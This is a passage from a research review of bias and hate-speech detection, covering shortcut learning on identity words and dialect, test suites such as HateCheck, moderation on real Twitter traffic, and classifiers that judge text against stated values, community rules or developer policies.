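| Mistral-7B | 0.720 | 0.756 | 0.861 | 0.895 |

Stereotype labels helped RoBERTa-large detect bias, but bias labels made no difference to how well it detected stereotypes. This makes sense if a stereotype is often part of what makes a sentence biased. Recognising the stereotype would then help with the harder task of detecting bias, whereas knowing that a sentence is biased would add little to the easier task of detecting stereotypes. The pattern did not hold for Mistral, which improved on both tasks, or for Gemma, which got worse on both.

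Part of the gain may have little to do with stereotypes. On ToxicBias, another bias dataset, Tomar and colleagues trained the three encoders on bias labels together with either stereotype labels from StereoSet or labels for positive or negative sentiment. Adding stereotype labels raised macro-F1 on bias by 0.030 to 0.061, and adding sentiment labels raised it by 0.014 to 0.043. For each encoder, the gain from sentiment was between about half and three quarters of the gain from stereotypes. These figures support the conclusion that the link between bias and stereotypes helps, but that a good part of the benefit comes from training on a second task of some kind. Tomar and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the improvement comes from the link.

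Training on labels made a larger difference than pairing them. Without this training, Gemma-7B scored 0.48 for bias on ToxicBias and 0.55 for stereotypes on StereoSet. After training on each dataset separately, it scored 0.60 and 0.86.

### Identity words and dialect as shortcuts

A detector can lower its training loss by using any feature that predicts the labels, even if that feature is not what the labels mean. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research showing that over 93% of the posts in SBIC that mention Jewish people are toxic. A model that treated the word "Jewish" as evidence of toxicity would classify nearly all of those posts correctly, but it would also flag nearly every harmless sentence elsewhere that contains the word.

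*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the first findings, which date from 2018 and 2019. In 2018, researchers showed that identity words become false signals of toxicity when they appear too often in the abusive training samples. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found the same problem with dialect. Models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if the tweet was in African American English. That year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all five. Some of the bias came from the labels, since annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect.

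A test set from the same source as the training data can hide a shortcut the classifier has learned, because the shortcut works on both. Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck to avoid this problem. They interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, reviewed earlier research, and wrote 3,728 short test cases in 29 groups, with each group testing one ability. Eighteen groups contain hateful cases, and the other 11 contain hard negatives, which are harmless sentences made by changing a hateful one as little as possible. For example, "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants".

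They ran the tests in late 2020 and early 2021 on their two BERT models and two commercial services. The table shows the percentage of cases that the BERT models and Google's Perspective service labelled correctly.

| Test | Example | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred | "I hate immigrants" | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 |
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two Muslims" | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
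| Praise of a group | "I love immigrants" | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| Negated hate | "No Muslim deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful" | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| Reclaimed slur | Friendly use within the group | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |

Perspective flagged nearly all the open hatred, but it also flagged 96% of the sentences that reject it. SiftNinja, the other commercial service, flagged only 9% of the hateful cases. It did well on most of the hard negatives because it flagged very little of anything.

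HateCheck tests the effect of the identity word by filling the same 421 sentence templates with each of seven group names. The first BERT model labelled 69% to 74% of the sentences correctly for six of the groups, but only 35% for women. Only the group name differed, so it must have caused the gap. Most of the templates are hateful (325 of the 421, by the count in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026)), so most of the errors for women are missed hate. A detector that relies on a shortcut can therefore miss hate against one group as well as wrongly flag text about another.

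These results are too old to measure any particular product, but the tests are still used. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends them to ten languages. Failing the tests is stronger evidence than passing them, because a model can classify every templated sentence correctly and still fail on the messier sentences that people post.

### Hard negatives and other remedies

The obvious remedy is to add the missing harmless examples to the training data. Röttger and colleagues expected more examples of negated hate, reclaimed slurs and counterspeech to improve their models, but did not test this. Writing such examples by hand is slow, so Hartvigsen and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 write them. Their dataset, ToxiGen, has 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. It has roughly equal numbers of toxic and harmless statements about each group, so a group's name no longer predicts the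 label.

For each group, the researchers collected 20 to 50 harmless sentences and a similar set of toxic ones, then showed GPT-3 a few from one set so that it would write similar ones. To get harder samples, they also used a toxicity classifier to help choose each word. The program chose the next word by a weighted sum of the log of its probability under GPT-3 and the log of the probability that the classifier gave to a chosen class. When the examples were harmless and the chosen class was "toxic", this tended to produce harmless sentences that the classifier was likely to flag as toxic. Reversing both choices produced toxic sentences that the classifier was likely to miss.

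Hartvigsen and colleagues then trained two existing detectors further on ToxiGen and tested them on three datasets of human writing. They measured AUC, the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC of HateBERT, an encoder trained on abusive text, rose from 0.60 to 0.71 on SBIC and from 0.47 to 0.66 on DynaHate, a set written partly to fool classifiers. A RoBERTa detector improved less, from 0.65 to 0.70 on SBIC and from 0.49 to 0.54 on DynaHate. Both detectors improved even though many of the training labels were wrong: human raters found only 67.7% of a sample of the ordinary "toxic" statements to be toxic. But AUC combines all kinds of error in one number, so these gains do not show how much less the detectors relied on the identity-word shortcut.

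Encoders trained today still learn the shortcut. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa on about 269,000 online comments labeled for toxicity and eight identities. They divided the test comments into 16 groups, one for each combination of identity and toxicity label, and measured each model's accuracy on its worst group. BERT classified about 92.6% of all comments correctly, but only 59.0% of those in its worst group. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored lower on its worst group, at 55.7%.

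To find the causes, the researchers had a language model propose surface patterns, such as certain words, as short programs that could be run on every comment. They kept ten patterns that were statistically linked to a label. Another model then rewrote comments to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and the researchers checked whether the detector's probability for the linked label fell. The probability fell for all ten patterns, six of which contained identity words.

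Retraining only the last layer, on data balanced across the patterns, raised worst-group accuracy to about 72% for both models. BERT's overall accuracy fell by less than two points. In one comparison, the version that suppressed identity words more strongly was more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones, for all eight identities. Abuse of a group usually names the group, so a detector that ignores identity words loses evidence of abuse, even though that evidence is weak.

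Dialect also remains a problem. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used detector, and found that its toxicity scores for African American English averaged 1.8 times those for Standard American English. Applying one threshold to everyone will therefore flag a larger share of posts in African American English, even if the platform considers the policy neutral.

### Detectors on real traffic

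Test sentences and balanced datasets cannot show how much these errors matter on a platform. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the question, uses 540,000 tweets sampled from everything posted publicly on Twitter during 24 hours in September 2022. The sample covers eight languages, plus four countries where English dominates. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's own policy. On average across languages, 0.29% were hateful. *HateDay* gives 0.7% for the same day because its definition is broader and includes attacks on political groups.

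The researchers tested popular open detectors and Perspective, and chose the best for each language by average precision.

| Language | Hateful tweets | Best average precision |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 0.21 |
| German | 0.25% | 0.12 |
| English | 0.19% | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 0.02 |

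A random ranking would score about the same as the share of tweets that are hateful, so the English score is nearly 60 times chance and the Turkish score only about 4 times. Even so, no threshold in any language gave both high precision and high recall. The researchers also prompted GPT-5.1, a much newer generative model, with a definition of hate speech, and it reached high recall only with very low precision.

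Offensive language was the main source of wrong flags. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, 38% on average were offensive but not hateful. Hateful tweets are so rare that even a perfect ranking would have filled only about 58% of those places with them, so the 38% is better evidence of what the detectors confuse with hate than of how often they do so. The detectors also wrongly flagged tweets that quoted hate, a weakness that HateCheck had exposed. One example in *HateDay*, from Tonneau and colleagues, is a tweet asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans".

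The scores were more useful for deciding which tweets people should read first. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. If 29 of 10,000 tweets were hateful, moderators would find 14 or 15 of them by reading the 320 with the highest scores, but would need to read about 5,000 at random to find as many. More than 95% of the 320 would still not be hateful.

Twitter was removing little hate at the time. Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, some perhaps deleted by the users who posted them, compared with 56% of scams and 50% of adult content. The researchers simulated a system in which moderators review the tweets that rank highest on hate score and early engagement (likes, replies and shares) combined. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, this system would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets in six languages. Preventing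 80% of such engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. The researchers assumed that moderators correctly judge every hateful tweet they see, although their own annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.50).

### What a bare label leaves out

A moderator in such a system may have to judge hundreds of flagged posts a day. Suppose the detector labels the post "No Muslim deserves to die" as "hateful", with a score of 0.97. The moderator cannot tell from this whether the detector reacted to "Muslim", to "deserves to die" or to both, or whether it took the word "No" into account. A real threat could receive the same label and score. The label also does not identify the group under attack, the stereotype or the rule.

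A developer can test whether the detector relies on an identity word by replacing "Muslim" with "person" and running it again. If the score drops sharply, it depended largely on that word. But each suspected cue needs a separate test, and the moderator has only the post and its label.

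## Judging text against a stated value or rule

A classifier that receives a value or rule as input along with the text can report the standard behind its label and apply a different standard each time. For example, it can flag a post endorsing a mayoral candidate under a gardening forum's rule against politics and allow the same post under the rules of a forum about local elections. A detector trained only on labels learns a single standard from its annotators' answers, and a platform that wants a different one has to retrain it.

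### Values and counter-values

Bang and colleagues tried this on sexism, using texts that people had already sorted into 19 categories such as pay gap, victim blaming and mansplaining. For each category, they wrote a value under which its texts count as sexist and a counter-value under which they count as non-sexist. The table shows three of the 19 pairs, paraphrased.

| Category | Value | Counter-value |
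|---|---|---|
| Pay gap | Men and women should earn the same for the same work | Women earn less because they contribute less |
| Victim blaming | Victims bear no responsibility for what was done to them | Victims are sometimes responsible |
| Threats | Making women feel threatened is inappropriate | Some threats to women can pass as jokes |

No training data of this kind existed, so the researchers had OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, write most of it:

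1. They labelled ten example texts for each value and counter-value, and put five of them in a prompt that asked for more.
2. OPT-175B wrote about 100 texts for each prompt, or about 200 per category.
3. They paired each text with the value (label "sexist") and again with the counter-value (label "non-sexist"). They also paired texts with values from unrelated categories (label "not applicable"). This gave 10,722 samples.
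4. They trained three small models, with at most 125 million parameters, on the value and the text joined by a separator.

The test set has 17,720 samples, divided equally among the three labels. It uses real texts from the original collection, and the researchers paired these texts with values in the same way. In the table, weighted F1 averages the three labels' F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is.

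| Method | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BART, trained on the generated texts | 74.1% | 74.4 |
| ALBERT, trained on reworded copies of the human examples (best baseline) | 62.9% | 58.8 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the human examples only | 64.5% | 55.2 |
| OPT-175B, with a few examples in its prompt | 55.2% | 54.8 |
| Answering from the value without reading the text | 66.7% | 53.3 |

The small BART model did far better than the huge model that generated its training data. But the test is easier than it looks, as the last row (a calculation, not an experiment) shows. In this test set, no value is paired with the label "non-sexist" and no counter-value is paired with "sexist". A program that output "sexist" for every value and "non-sexist" for every counter-value would therefore be right on two thirds of the samples. To get the rest right, it would only need to detect when the text and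 the value concern different topics, without working out what the value implies about the text.

The test labels also follow from this construction, because nobody judged the texts again under the 38 values. Every text in the "threats" category is automatically labeled non-sexist under the counter-value that some threats can pass as jokes. But that value doesn't specify which threats, and a human judge might well say that a given text isn't one of them.

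In a second experiment, Bang and colleagues left three categories out of training and tested only on those, which makes the result more relevant to a developer who wants to write new values. The best weighted F1 was 56.6, while OPT-175B scored 30.2, about as well as guessing. The quality of the generated texts also varied. People judged 69% of a sample about the pay gap to be both relevant and sexist, but only 25% of a sample about internalised sexism (sexist remarks by women). BART did much worse on the internalised sexism category.

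### Rules that communities enforce

Moderators on the discussion site Reddit judge comments every day against the rules of their own community. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* classifies these rules by topic, from respect for others to the correct way to tag a post. A moderator who removes a comment sometimes replies with the rule it broke. In *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) used these replies to build NormVio, a dataset whose labels come from moderators' actual decisions. They kept the replies that cited a rule by its number or exact words, and recovered about 20,000 of the removed comments from an archive.

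One of their models reads a comment and the text of one rule, joined by a separator, and decides whether the comment breaks the rule. It learns from three kinds of pair:

| Comment | Rule | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by a moderator | The rule the moderator cited | Positive |
| Left up in a similar conversation under the same post | The same rule | Negative |
| Removed by a moderator | Another rule of the same community, picked at random | Negative |

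The model learns what acceptable comments look like from the comments that moderators left up. If these were the only negative samples, it could ignore the rule and simply learn which comments moderators tend to remove. Pairing removed comments with rules they didn't break prevents this. For example, "Here's my referral code!" is a negative sample when paired with the rule "No Politics", even though a moderator removed it.

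To check a new comment, the system pairs it with each of the community's rules and gives any rule the comment seems to break as the explanation. Park and colleagues contrast a notice that says only "potential hate speech detected" with one that says the comment breaks the community's Rule 2, against racial slurs. The second notice is what Calabrese and colleagues call a generic explanation. It identifies the rule the model applied, but not the words that broke it or how the model compared those words with the rule.

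NormVio also shows that a hate-speech detector would miss many rule violations. Only 55% of the removed comments broke rules about incivility or hate speech, and Google's Perspective service missed 42% of all the violations. Classifiers that sorted violations into nine broad types reached an F1 of up to 0.79 when they had information about the community as well as the comment. These scores can't be compared with those of the model that takes rules as input, because Park and colleagues tested that model on many more negative pairs.

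The negatives in NormVio are less certain than the positives. Moderators miss some violations, so a comment left up may still break a rule. A rule picked at random may also fit the comment, because rules overlap. In a World of Warcraft community, a moderator removed a comment that called another user an idiot, citing a civility rule that also mentions harassment. Another community might have separate rules for civility and harassment, and a moderator there would probably cite just one.

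The written rule may not be the whole standard. The criteria behind Reddit removals often remain opaque, so *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) trains a separate classifier on each community's past deletions to find the expressions its moderators act on. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) gave two models, Jev and Laya, both the written rules and five similar cases that moderators had already decided. Both models return a choice and a probability without a written explanation. The past cases helped Jev pick the exact rule. For Laya, they often only changed how frequently it found a violation, without making it better at telling violations from acceptable comments. Language models also struggled to recognise unwritten values in *VASTU* (2026), a benchmark covering 15 Reddit communities.

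### Models that supply the norm themselves

Some models receive only the text and generate the relevant norm as the reason for their judgement. Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *ProsocialDialog*, trained one called Canary to screen conversations with chatbots. Its training data are about 58,000 conversations in which the language model GPT-3 played a person who raises something problematic, and crowd workers wrote constructive replies. For each reply, the workers chose or wrote one or two rules of thumb, such as "You should look out for others." Some rules of thumb were written by negating implied statements from SBIC. For example, the stereotype that Asians are unsuited to Hollywood films became a rule that it is wrong to think so.

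Canary writes a label and then a rule of thumb. For a prank emergency call, it would write "needs caution" followed by "It is wrong to call 911 just for fun." The best version labelled 77.1% of the test conversations correctly, compared with 72.8% for a BERT classifier trained on the same data. That version had first been trained on a large collection of moral judgements, which may account for much of the difference, since the same model without that training scored 73.4%.

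Because Canary writes from left to right, it has settled on the label before it writes a word of the rule. In symbols, the probability of label s and rule r for conversation c is

p(s, r | c) = p(s | c) × p(r | s, c)

and the rule does not appear in the first factor. The rule is a reason supplied afterwards, whereas in NormVio the rule is an input that can change the label. Kim and colleagues report that Canary sometimes writes rules that have nothing to do with the conversation. Its rules can still be useful to another model. When GPT-3 received them in its prompt, human judges preferred its replies two to three times as often as the replies it wrote without them.

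Several values may apply to the same case and conflict, which a single rule of thumb doesn't show. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built a model called Kaleido to list these values. They had GPT-4 write 218,000 values, rights and duties for 31,000 everyday situations, then trained Kaleido on the result to propose a value, estimate its relevance, say whether it supports or opposes the action, and explain the connection. For example, if someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, honesty opposes the lie but the friend's well-being supports it.

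Kaleido can also reach a verdict V on an action a, by adding up its values:

V(a) = Σ R(v | a) × V(v | a)

Here R(v | a) is the relevance of value v, and V(v | a) is its direction, for or against the action. Suppose honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and counts entirely against the lie, while the friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.6 and counts entirely in favour. The verdict is then against the lie. A user who does not want honesty to count can set its weight to zero, which changes the verdict. The listed values and weights fully determine the sum, and the sentence explaining each value does not affect it.

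In a test of the version with 3 billion parameters, people rated 92.6% of those sentences as good explanations of how values bear on everyday actions. But the same version was poor at detecting offensive posts in SBIC, a task for which it had no specific training. It labelled 64.4% of the posts correctly, while always giving the most common label would have scored 63.1%. Its score rose to 69.3% after Sorensen and colleagues adjusted its outputs for the frequency of the labels in the data, but Delphi, a model trained directly on moral judgements, scored 82.9%.

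Kaleido could also generate a far-fetched value that justifies something indefensible. Sorensen and colleagues checked for this with ten clearly bad actions and ten clearly good ones, and found no values supporting the bad actions or opposing the good ones. They call the evidence limited because they tested only 20 cases.

### Policies written by the developer

Newer systems replace the single value or rule with a policy that defines a harm, lists what counts and what doesn't, and gives borderline examples. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to apply such policies. Their main concern was that a model might ignore the policy and rely on a general sense of what is offensive. They therefore wrote stricter and looser versions of each policy and labelled the same posts under all of them. A post that violates one version may be acceptable under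 another, so a model that ignores the policy gets many labels wrong.

This resembles Bang and colleagues' value and counter-value, except that the labels come from reading each post against each policy. The researchers had Claude 3 Opus reword a policy without changing its meaning, then used a tool based on GPT-4 to label the posts under both wordings. People reviewed the posts whose labels differed, and the researchers rewrote the policy until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9.

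CoPE reached an F1 of 0.91 for hate speech on posts and policy versions kept out of training, compared with 0.87 for the much larger GPT-4o. For harassment, the scores were 0.73 and 0.30. These tests used labels made by the same procedure as the training labels, which probably favoured CoPE. The two models tied at 0.84 on Ethos, a hate-speech dataset from other researchers.

CoPE returns only a 0 or 1, so the policy is the only explanation for a flag. The method also needs policies that different readers apply in the same way. Chakrabarti and colleagues left out any policy that depends on whether a claim is true or what an author intended. A platform would struggle to write a rule against implied stereotypes under those limits, because readers often infer the stereotype from what they take the author to mean.

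OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b. The model takes a written policy and a text, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a label. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the approach comes from an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which the company trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. A developer can change the policy without retraining the model. For instance, a games forum could write a policy to find posts about cheating and revise it after reading the reasoning behind a wrong flag.

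OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the results of a test in which the models received several policies at once. A model gets a text right only if its labels are correct under every policy.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before the safeguard training) | 32.5% |

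Multi-policy accuracy understates how often the individual labels were right. If each text came with five policies and errors were independent, a multi-policy accuracy of 46.3% would mean that about 86% of the individual labels were right. The safeguard training raised the larger model's score by nearly 14 points. That model's lead over gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose model, was small and did not hold on every test. On ToxicChat, a public dataset of user questions to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking had an F1 of 81.0 and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had 79.3.

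OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which works from the policy alone. A platform with a stable policy and many past decisions may therefore be better off training its own classifier. Reasoning about every post is also slow and takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner examines.

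The written reasoning needs checking too. OpenAI did not directly optimise it during training, and warns that it can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy given to the model. For example, a moderator might read that a post breaks a ban on "generalisations about nationalities" when the policy bans only insults. The notice in NormVio cannot misstate a rule in this way because the system copies the rule word for word, though it can still cite the wrong one. *LPG* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its model reasons about the user's intent and the policies that seem relevant, then returns a verdict with the numbers of the violated policies, which a moderator can look up.

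### Tests of policy-reading models

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues independently tested how well models apply a real platform's policy. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand, many with images, and gave the models up to 3,000 words of policy. They did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, which accepts only text. The table shows results on 1,000 randomly drawn posts, of which about 27 broke the policy.

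| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Mistral | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Shieldstral | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

Shieldstral is a guard model built from Mistral and trained to apply whatever policy it is given. It flagged 34% of the random posts, over three times as many as Mistral did without that training, so training a model to follow policies doesn't guarantee that it will follow a particular one well. The smaller gaps in the table mean little because there are only 27 or so violations, and a single post changes recall by almost four percentage points.

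When the policy gave only a short definition of each label, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Detailed guidelines also helped Röttger and colleagues' human annotators.

Even the full policy left room for interpretation. Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 and another model, Qwen 3.5, to cite the parts of the policy that supported their decisions. When the two models disagreed about a post, they also tended to cite different rules. For example, one post crudely insulted Christ and also insulted the reader. Gemma 4 labeled it intolerance because it targets Christians, while Qwen 3.5 labeled it rude because of the language. Two of the researchers then judged which model had decided better in each disagreement, and they agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict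 (a kappa of 0.27). A model can therefore cite the policy accurately without settling whether its label is right.

Developers continue to build both classifiers that take a policy as input and classifiers that don't. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model that accepts a custom policy and otherwise uses a default one. With reasoning switched off, its F1 ranged from 0.72 to 1.00 across five custom policies. The classifier in *Iris Content Guard* (2026) receives no policy when it is in use. Most of the models compared with it, including both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard, were given a policy with 14 categories. OpenAI has published a guide to writing policies and, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), a set of ready-made ones.

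### Who chooses the value

Bang and colleagues argue that values should be explicit because every sexism classifier applies some idea of sexism, and training on labels alone hides that idea. People in different cultures and periods have disagreed about what is sexist. The researchers think society, ethicists and social scientists should define the values, and engineers should build only the mechanism that applies them. Explicit rules are also easier to challenge, because a user can read a rule and call it unfair but can hardly do the same with 40,000 labelled posts.

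A value can be clearly stated and still be unacceptable. One of the counter-values in the study is that women need physical punishment for misbehaviour such as adultery. A classifier that applied it correctly would label a text approving of such punishment "non-sexist". Bang and colleagues say they do not endorse these views and included them to represent perspectives that exist. The label's name is part of the problem, because "non-sexist" sounds like a finding about the text itself. A more accurate label would be "consistent with the stated value".

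Who states the value also matters. OpenAI says of gpt-oss-safeguard that "the developer always decides what policy to use". The developer is usually neither the person whose post the model judges nor a member of the group the post is about. A platform owner could write a policy that permits stereotypes about an unpopular minority, and the model would be working as intended when it didn't flag them.

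The alternative is to hold every text to norms that people broadly share, whatever the platform's owner prefers. Canary's rules of thumb are an attempt at this. Sorensen and colleagues provide some philosophical support by distinguishing pluralism, the view that several values can be correct and still conflict, from relativism, the view that no moral system is more correct than another. A pluralist can accept that people weigh honesty and kindness differently when the two conflict, and still reject the claim that adultery justifies beating a woman. Human rights are one candidate for a shared minimum, and Sorensen and colleagues found 40 of the 41 rights they extracted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in their data.

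"Shared" norms come from particular people. Nearly all of the workers who wrote Canary's rules lived in the United States, and most were white and leaned liberal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their norms may favour majority opinion, and that dominant groups have historically used such norms to justify oppression. Norms also differ among English-speaking countries and change over time. Kaleido's values came from GPT-4, which may also favour the majority. Sorensen and colleagues had 613 people from varied backgrounds review a sample of these values and found no significant differences between groups in how much they agreed with them, but all the reviewers lived in the United States.

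The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because shared norms can also be written down. A platform could set minimum rules for everyone, such as a ban on dehumanising any group, and let each community add its own. Reddit already has site-wide rules above those of its communities. A classifier could check a post against both sets and report which rule it broke, so the author would know whether to complain to the community's moderators or to the company. The company would still write the minimum rules, however. And no one else can require a developer who runs an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard on its own machines to include such rules in its policy.

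## Training a model to write the explanation with the label

A developer who wants a written explanation as well as a label has to decide which comes first, because the explanation can affect the label only if the model writes it first. Canary, which screens chatbot conversations, writes its label and then a rule of thumb, while gpt-oss-safeguard writes its reasoning before the label.

### Three designs

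A label-first model works in this order:

p(label, explanation | text) = p(label | text) × p(explanation | text, label)

An explanation-first model reverses it:

p(label, explanation | text) = p(explanation | text) × p(label | text, explanation)

In the third design, a classifier C produces the label and a separate model E explains it:

p_C(label | text) × p_E(explanation | text, label)

This looks like the label-first formula, but here the two factors come from models that share no weights.

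| Design | What the explanation can change in training | What it can change in use |
|---|---|---|
| Label-first | The weights that also produce the label | Nothing, because the label comes before it |
| Explanation-first | The weights that also produce the label, including how the model gets from an explanation to a label | The label |
| Separate explainer | Only the explainer's weights | Nothing, unless a person reads it and overrules the classifier |

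The loss for a label-first sample is −ln p(label | text) − ln p(explanation | text, label), and training reduces both terms by adjusting the same weights. To predict the words "women are less qualified" after the post about hiring standards, the model has to pick up what the post suggests about women's competence, and it can use the same information to predict the label. Training on explanations can therefore improve a label-first model even though the model never reads an explanation before deciding. It can also do harm, because a long explanation can outweigh the label in the loss. If the training program averages the loss over one label token and 99 explanation tokens, the label counts for only 1% of the average.

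In use, a label-first model can stop after the label, which saves computation and leaves the decision unchanged. An explanation-first model has to write the explanation every time, and a different explanation can lead to a different label. Suppose such a model reads "It's a myth that women can't drive". With probability 0.7 it writes an explanation that mentions the word "myth", and then gives the post a 5% chance of being a stereotype. With probability 0.3 it overlooks the word and puts the chance at 95%. Averaged over both explanations, the score is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.32, but a single run returns either 0.05 or 0.95. This may partly explain why the reasoning classifier that Chegini and colleagues tested gave many of its wrong flags scores as high as its correct ones.

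### The Social Bias Frames model

Sap and colleagues built an early label-first model from SBIC, their corpus of posts with implied statements. They turned each annotated post into one sequence of tokens, in this order:

1. the post
2. four yes-or-no answers, on sexual content, offensiveness, intent to offend and whether the post targets a group
3. the target group
4. the implied statement
5. a yes-or-no answer on whether the author belongs to the group

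Each possible answer to a yes-or-no question had its own token. The researchers then trained the language models GPT and GPT-2 to predict every token from the ones before it, with the loss

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₀, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where wᵢ is a token and N is the length of the sequence. The model is label-first for offensiveness, but it answers the question about the author only after writing the implied statement. If a post is not offensive, the fields for the group and the statement are empty and add nothing to the loss.

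On the test set, the GPT-2 version had an F1 of 78.8 (out of 100) for offensiveness. Its precision was 89.8 and its recall 70.2, so it missed about three in ten offensive posts. On ROUGE-L, which measures how much a text overlaps with the annotators' wording, it scored 71.3 for the target group but only 46.5 for the implied statement. Groups are easier to get right because the corpus contains only about 1,400 of them.

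The model often wrote a familiar stereotype about the group instead of the one in the post. In one post, a teacher calls a Black pupil a disgrace to his race because he throws a paper ball at the trash and misses. The annotators' statements are mostly about basketball, but the model wrote "black people are trash", apparently taking "trash" from the post. For a complaint about all-female casts, it named no group. It did better when the post came close to stating the stereotype. A moderator would therefore get the least help with posts that only hint at a stereotype, which are the ones that most need explaining.

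The model could also contradict itself by labeling a post inoffensive and then naming a group that the post offended. Sap and colleagues tried recalculating the yes-or-no answers using the generated text and choosing the most probable combination, but this improved the results only slightly.

In *CO-STAR*, Kwon and Gopalan (2021) tried to make the implied statements more specific. They had annotators relabel 12,075 SBIC posts, writing each implied statement as a group, followed by one of eight linking words such as "are" or "should" and the rest of the claim. The annotators also named the underlying concept in at most three words, such as "athletic skill" for the post about the paper ball. Kwon and Gopalan then trained GPT-2 to write the concept before the statement, after it or not at all.

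The researchers compared the outputs for 500 posts and found that most were similar. Where they differed, the concept-first model's output depended heavily on the concept it generated. For a joke implying that Black children have no fathers, it generated the concept "domestic violence" and then a statement that Black fathers are abusive. The model trained without concepts correctly generated a statement about absent fathers. For a joke about child abuse, only the concept-first model identified the subject. An explanation-first classifier runs the same risk of being misled by an earlier mistake, because its explanation becomes part of the input for the label. This evidence is anecdotal because it comes from a handful of posts that the researchers judged themselves.

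### HARE and the missing steps

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) argued in *HARE* that models learn little from SBIC's implied statements because the statements leave out too much. For the joke "How dark is my humour? It picks cotton", the annotation is "black folks are slaves". The annotation doesn't connect "dark" with skin colour or cotton picking with American slavery, so a model trained on it must work out both connections itself.

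Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the missing steps, using two prompts. They used the first, Fr-HARE (Free-HARE), to ask whether a post is offensive and why, ending with "Let's explain step by step." They used the second, Co-HARE (Conditioned-HARE), to give the model the target group and implied statement that annotators had recorded, and to ask how the post leads to that statement. Posts labelled inoffensive have neither annotation, so they get the Fr-HARE prompt in both versions.

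The rest of the method is the same for both:

1. GPT-3.5 writes several explanations per post: four for SBIC and eight for Implicit Hate, a dataset of tweets.
2. GPT-3.5 reads the post again with each explanation and chooses a label.
3. If that label matches the one in the dataset, the explanation goes into the training data, after the label.
4. If it does not match, a filter drops the explanation but keeps the post with its correct label.
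5. A smaller model trains on the result and learns to write the label and then the explanation.

The explanations cost about $40 for each version of the method. The table gives F1 for Flan-T5-large, a model with 780 million parameters. For the last two columns, the researchers trained it on SBIC and tested it on datasets it had not been trained on.

| What the model learned to write | SBIC | Implicit Hate | HateXplain | DynaHate |
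|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 82.8 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| Label, then human annotations | 83.7 | 73.1 | 74.5 | 67.4 |
| Label, then Fr-HARE explanation | 86.2 | 74.6 | 78.9 | 75.2 |
| Label, then Co-HARE explanation | 85.6 | 76.7 | 78.5 | 75.0 |

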